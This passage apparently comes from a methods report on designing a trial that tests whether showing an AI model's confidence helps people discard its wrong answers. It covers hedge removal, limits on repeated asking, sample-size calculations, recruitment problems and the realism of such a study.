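Removing confidence signals is harder than adding them. If an editor deletes "I'm not certain, but" from an answer, the rest sounds sure, so participants in the plain arm could read every answer as confident. The researchers could remove such phrases from all three model arms and show confidence only as a label, with a neutral label of the same size in the plain arm. That would fit the guidelines' advice to give all arms matching interfaces. Some hedges also contain facts, as in "1932, though some sources say 1934", where deleting the second date would change the answer.

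### Limiting how often people ask

Participants in the plain arm can still get a confidence signal by asking the same question again and seeing whether the answer changes. To study this, researchers would need to store several answers to each question or use a live model. They could then randomly assign half the participants in each model arm to ask each question only once and let the other half ask it as often as they like.

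If unlimited asking helps people more in the plain arm than in the informative arm, participants in the plain arm were probably using disagreement between answers to replace the missing confidence. Researchers could check this in the claim-level record by seeing whether people dropped the answers that had changed. The limit on asking should apply only to repeated questions. If it also stopped people from asking what a term meant or supplying a missing detail, the researchers would be measuring the value of conversation. They would also have to block other chatbots, since participants could find disagreement by asking a second model.

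### How many people it would take

Suppose the researchers expect 60% of final answers to be right in one arm and 70% in another. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

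The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. The products measure how much individual answers vary. The divisor is the squared difference between the arms, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the required number.

This assumes that the answers are independent, but 20 answers from one person aren't. A careful person tends to be careful throughout, so another answer from them adds less information than one from somebody new. If the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.1, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9. Each arm then needs about 1,023 answers, which takes 52 people per arm, or 208 across four arms.

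The guidelines recommend a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, at which the same calculation gives 87 people per arm. The expected difference affects the required sample size even more. If participants in the illustration have the weaker fallback and heed only half of the hedges, the informative arm scores 60 and the shuffled arm 54. Detecting that 6-point gap takes about 155 people per arm, even at the looser 5% false-alarm rate. The median trial discussed by Paskov and colleagues had fewer people than that in total.

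Comparing the effects on right and wrong answers requires even more participants. Suppose informative confidence makes people drop an extra 15% of wrong answers and an extra 5% of right ones. To show that people are being selective, researchers have to detect the 10-point difference between those effects. If half of the model's answers are wrong, each effect is estimated from only half of the data, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of a single estimate based on all the data.

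The variance is therefore four times as large, which matches the guidelines' figure of about four times the sample for testing this kind of interaction. In the example above, 52 people per arm would become 208. The number needed may be lower, because someone who trusts the model more than most people do will keep more of both its right and its wrong answers, and comparing the two within one person cancels out this tendency.

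A trial can compare the plain and informative displays with fewer participants by randomising answers instead of people. Each participant sees the model's confidence on a random half of their questions. Differences between careful and careless people then cancel out, and about 32 participants could replace 104, if seeing confidence on some answers doesn't change how people treat the rest. The same participant can't see both the shuffled and informative displays, because they would form a single, blended idea of how far to trust the numbers.

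*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* puts description ahead of hypothesis testing and argues that regulators don't currently need uplift studies to give a single yes-or-no answer. For a laboratory trial with ten participants, a careful description of which errors people caught would be more useful than an underpowered test. But description alone can't separate the effect of a model's hedge from the doubts people already had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to state what their study does and doesn't have the power to show, which would let readers judge how much a small trial's counts can show.

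### Recruiting for the arm without a model

METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it repeated its developer trial with 57 developers, starting in August 2025. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. With AI, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time for developers from the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the real gain was probably larger, since the missing people and tasks were likely those that AI helped most.

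A trial of filtering is partly protected from this problem. Only the internet arm works without a model, and people in the other three arms have no obvious reason to prefer one to another. If a team couldn't recruit enough people willing to work without AI, it could drop the internet arm. The team could then no longer measure uplift, but it could still compare the other three arms. Setting fixed tasks, which METR is considering for its own research, would also stop participants from holding back tasks they would rather do with AI.

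### What the trial would cost in realism

According to METR, the eight-week laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but finding skilled staff is the bigger obstacle. The four-arm trial would cost much less if participants answered questions at a computer. Laboratory researchers could then apply the claim-level count to the chats from their own trials without adding arms.

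For safety, the trial would have to use questions about harmless stand-in tasks. Its results might not apply to dangerous subjects, where a model may hedge differently because its developer has trained it to be cautious. Without participants, researchers could still measure how well the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers on restricted questions, but this would not show how people respond to the model's hedges.

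The questions also have to be hard enough that the model makes mistakes often enough to study. If it is right 95% of the time, a participant with 20 questions will see one error on average, which is too few to show how people handle errors. Choosing questions that the model often gets wrong solves this, but people who see many errors may grow more suspicious than they would in ordinary use.

Participants' incentives will also affect the result. If a right answer earns one point, a blank earns nothing and a wrong answer loses four, participants gain on average by answering only when their chance of being right is above 80%. That gives them a reason to look for signs of doubt in the model's answers. They have much less reason to do so with hourly pay and no penalty, as in most of Zhang's trial. A penalty is probably closer to laboratory work, where a wrong answer can waste weeks. Running the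 trial with two penalty sizes would show how much this affects the result. However, Paskov and colleagues point out that strong incentives can tempt people in the internet arm to use a chatbot secretly. People in the plain arm could do the same, and their own chatbot would show them the hedges that the researchers had removed.

Measuring people's judgement can make them more careful. A participant who has to rate their confidence before seeing each answer, or tick a box to say whether they used it, will think about reliability more than they would at home. Several developers in Becker and colleagues' study said that being in the experiment had sometimes led them to overuse AI. Researchers could ask only a random half of the participants these questions and check whether the other half discard answers at the same rate.

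The display would also differ from what real products show, because a percentage beside every answer is easier to notice and compare than a "may" within a paragraph. If people in the informative arm did no better than those in the shuffled arm, they would be unlikely to do better with ordinary hedges. A better result would show only that people can use a model's confidence when it is laid out for them. To learn whether they use it in an ordinary chat window, the researchers could add an arm in which participants see the model's original wording, including its hedges.
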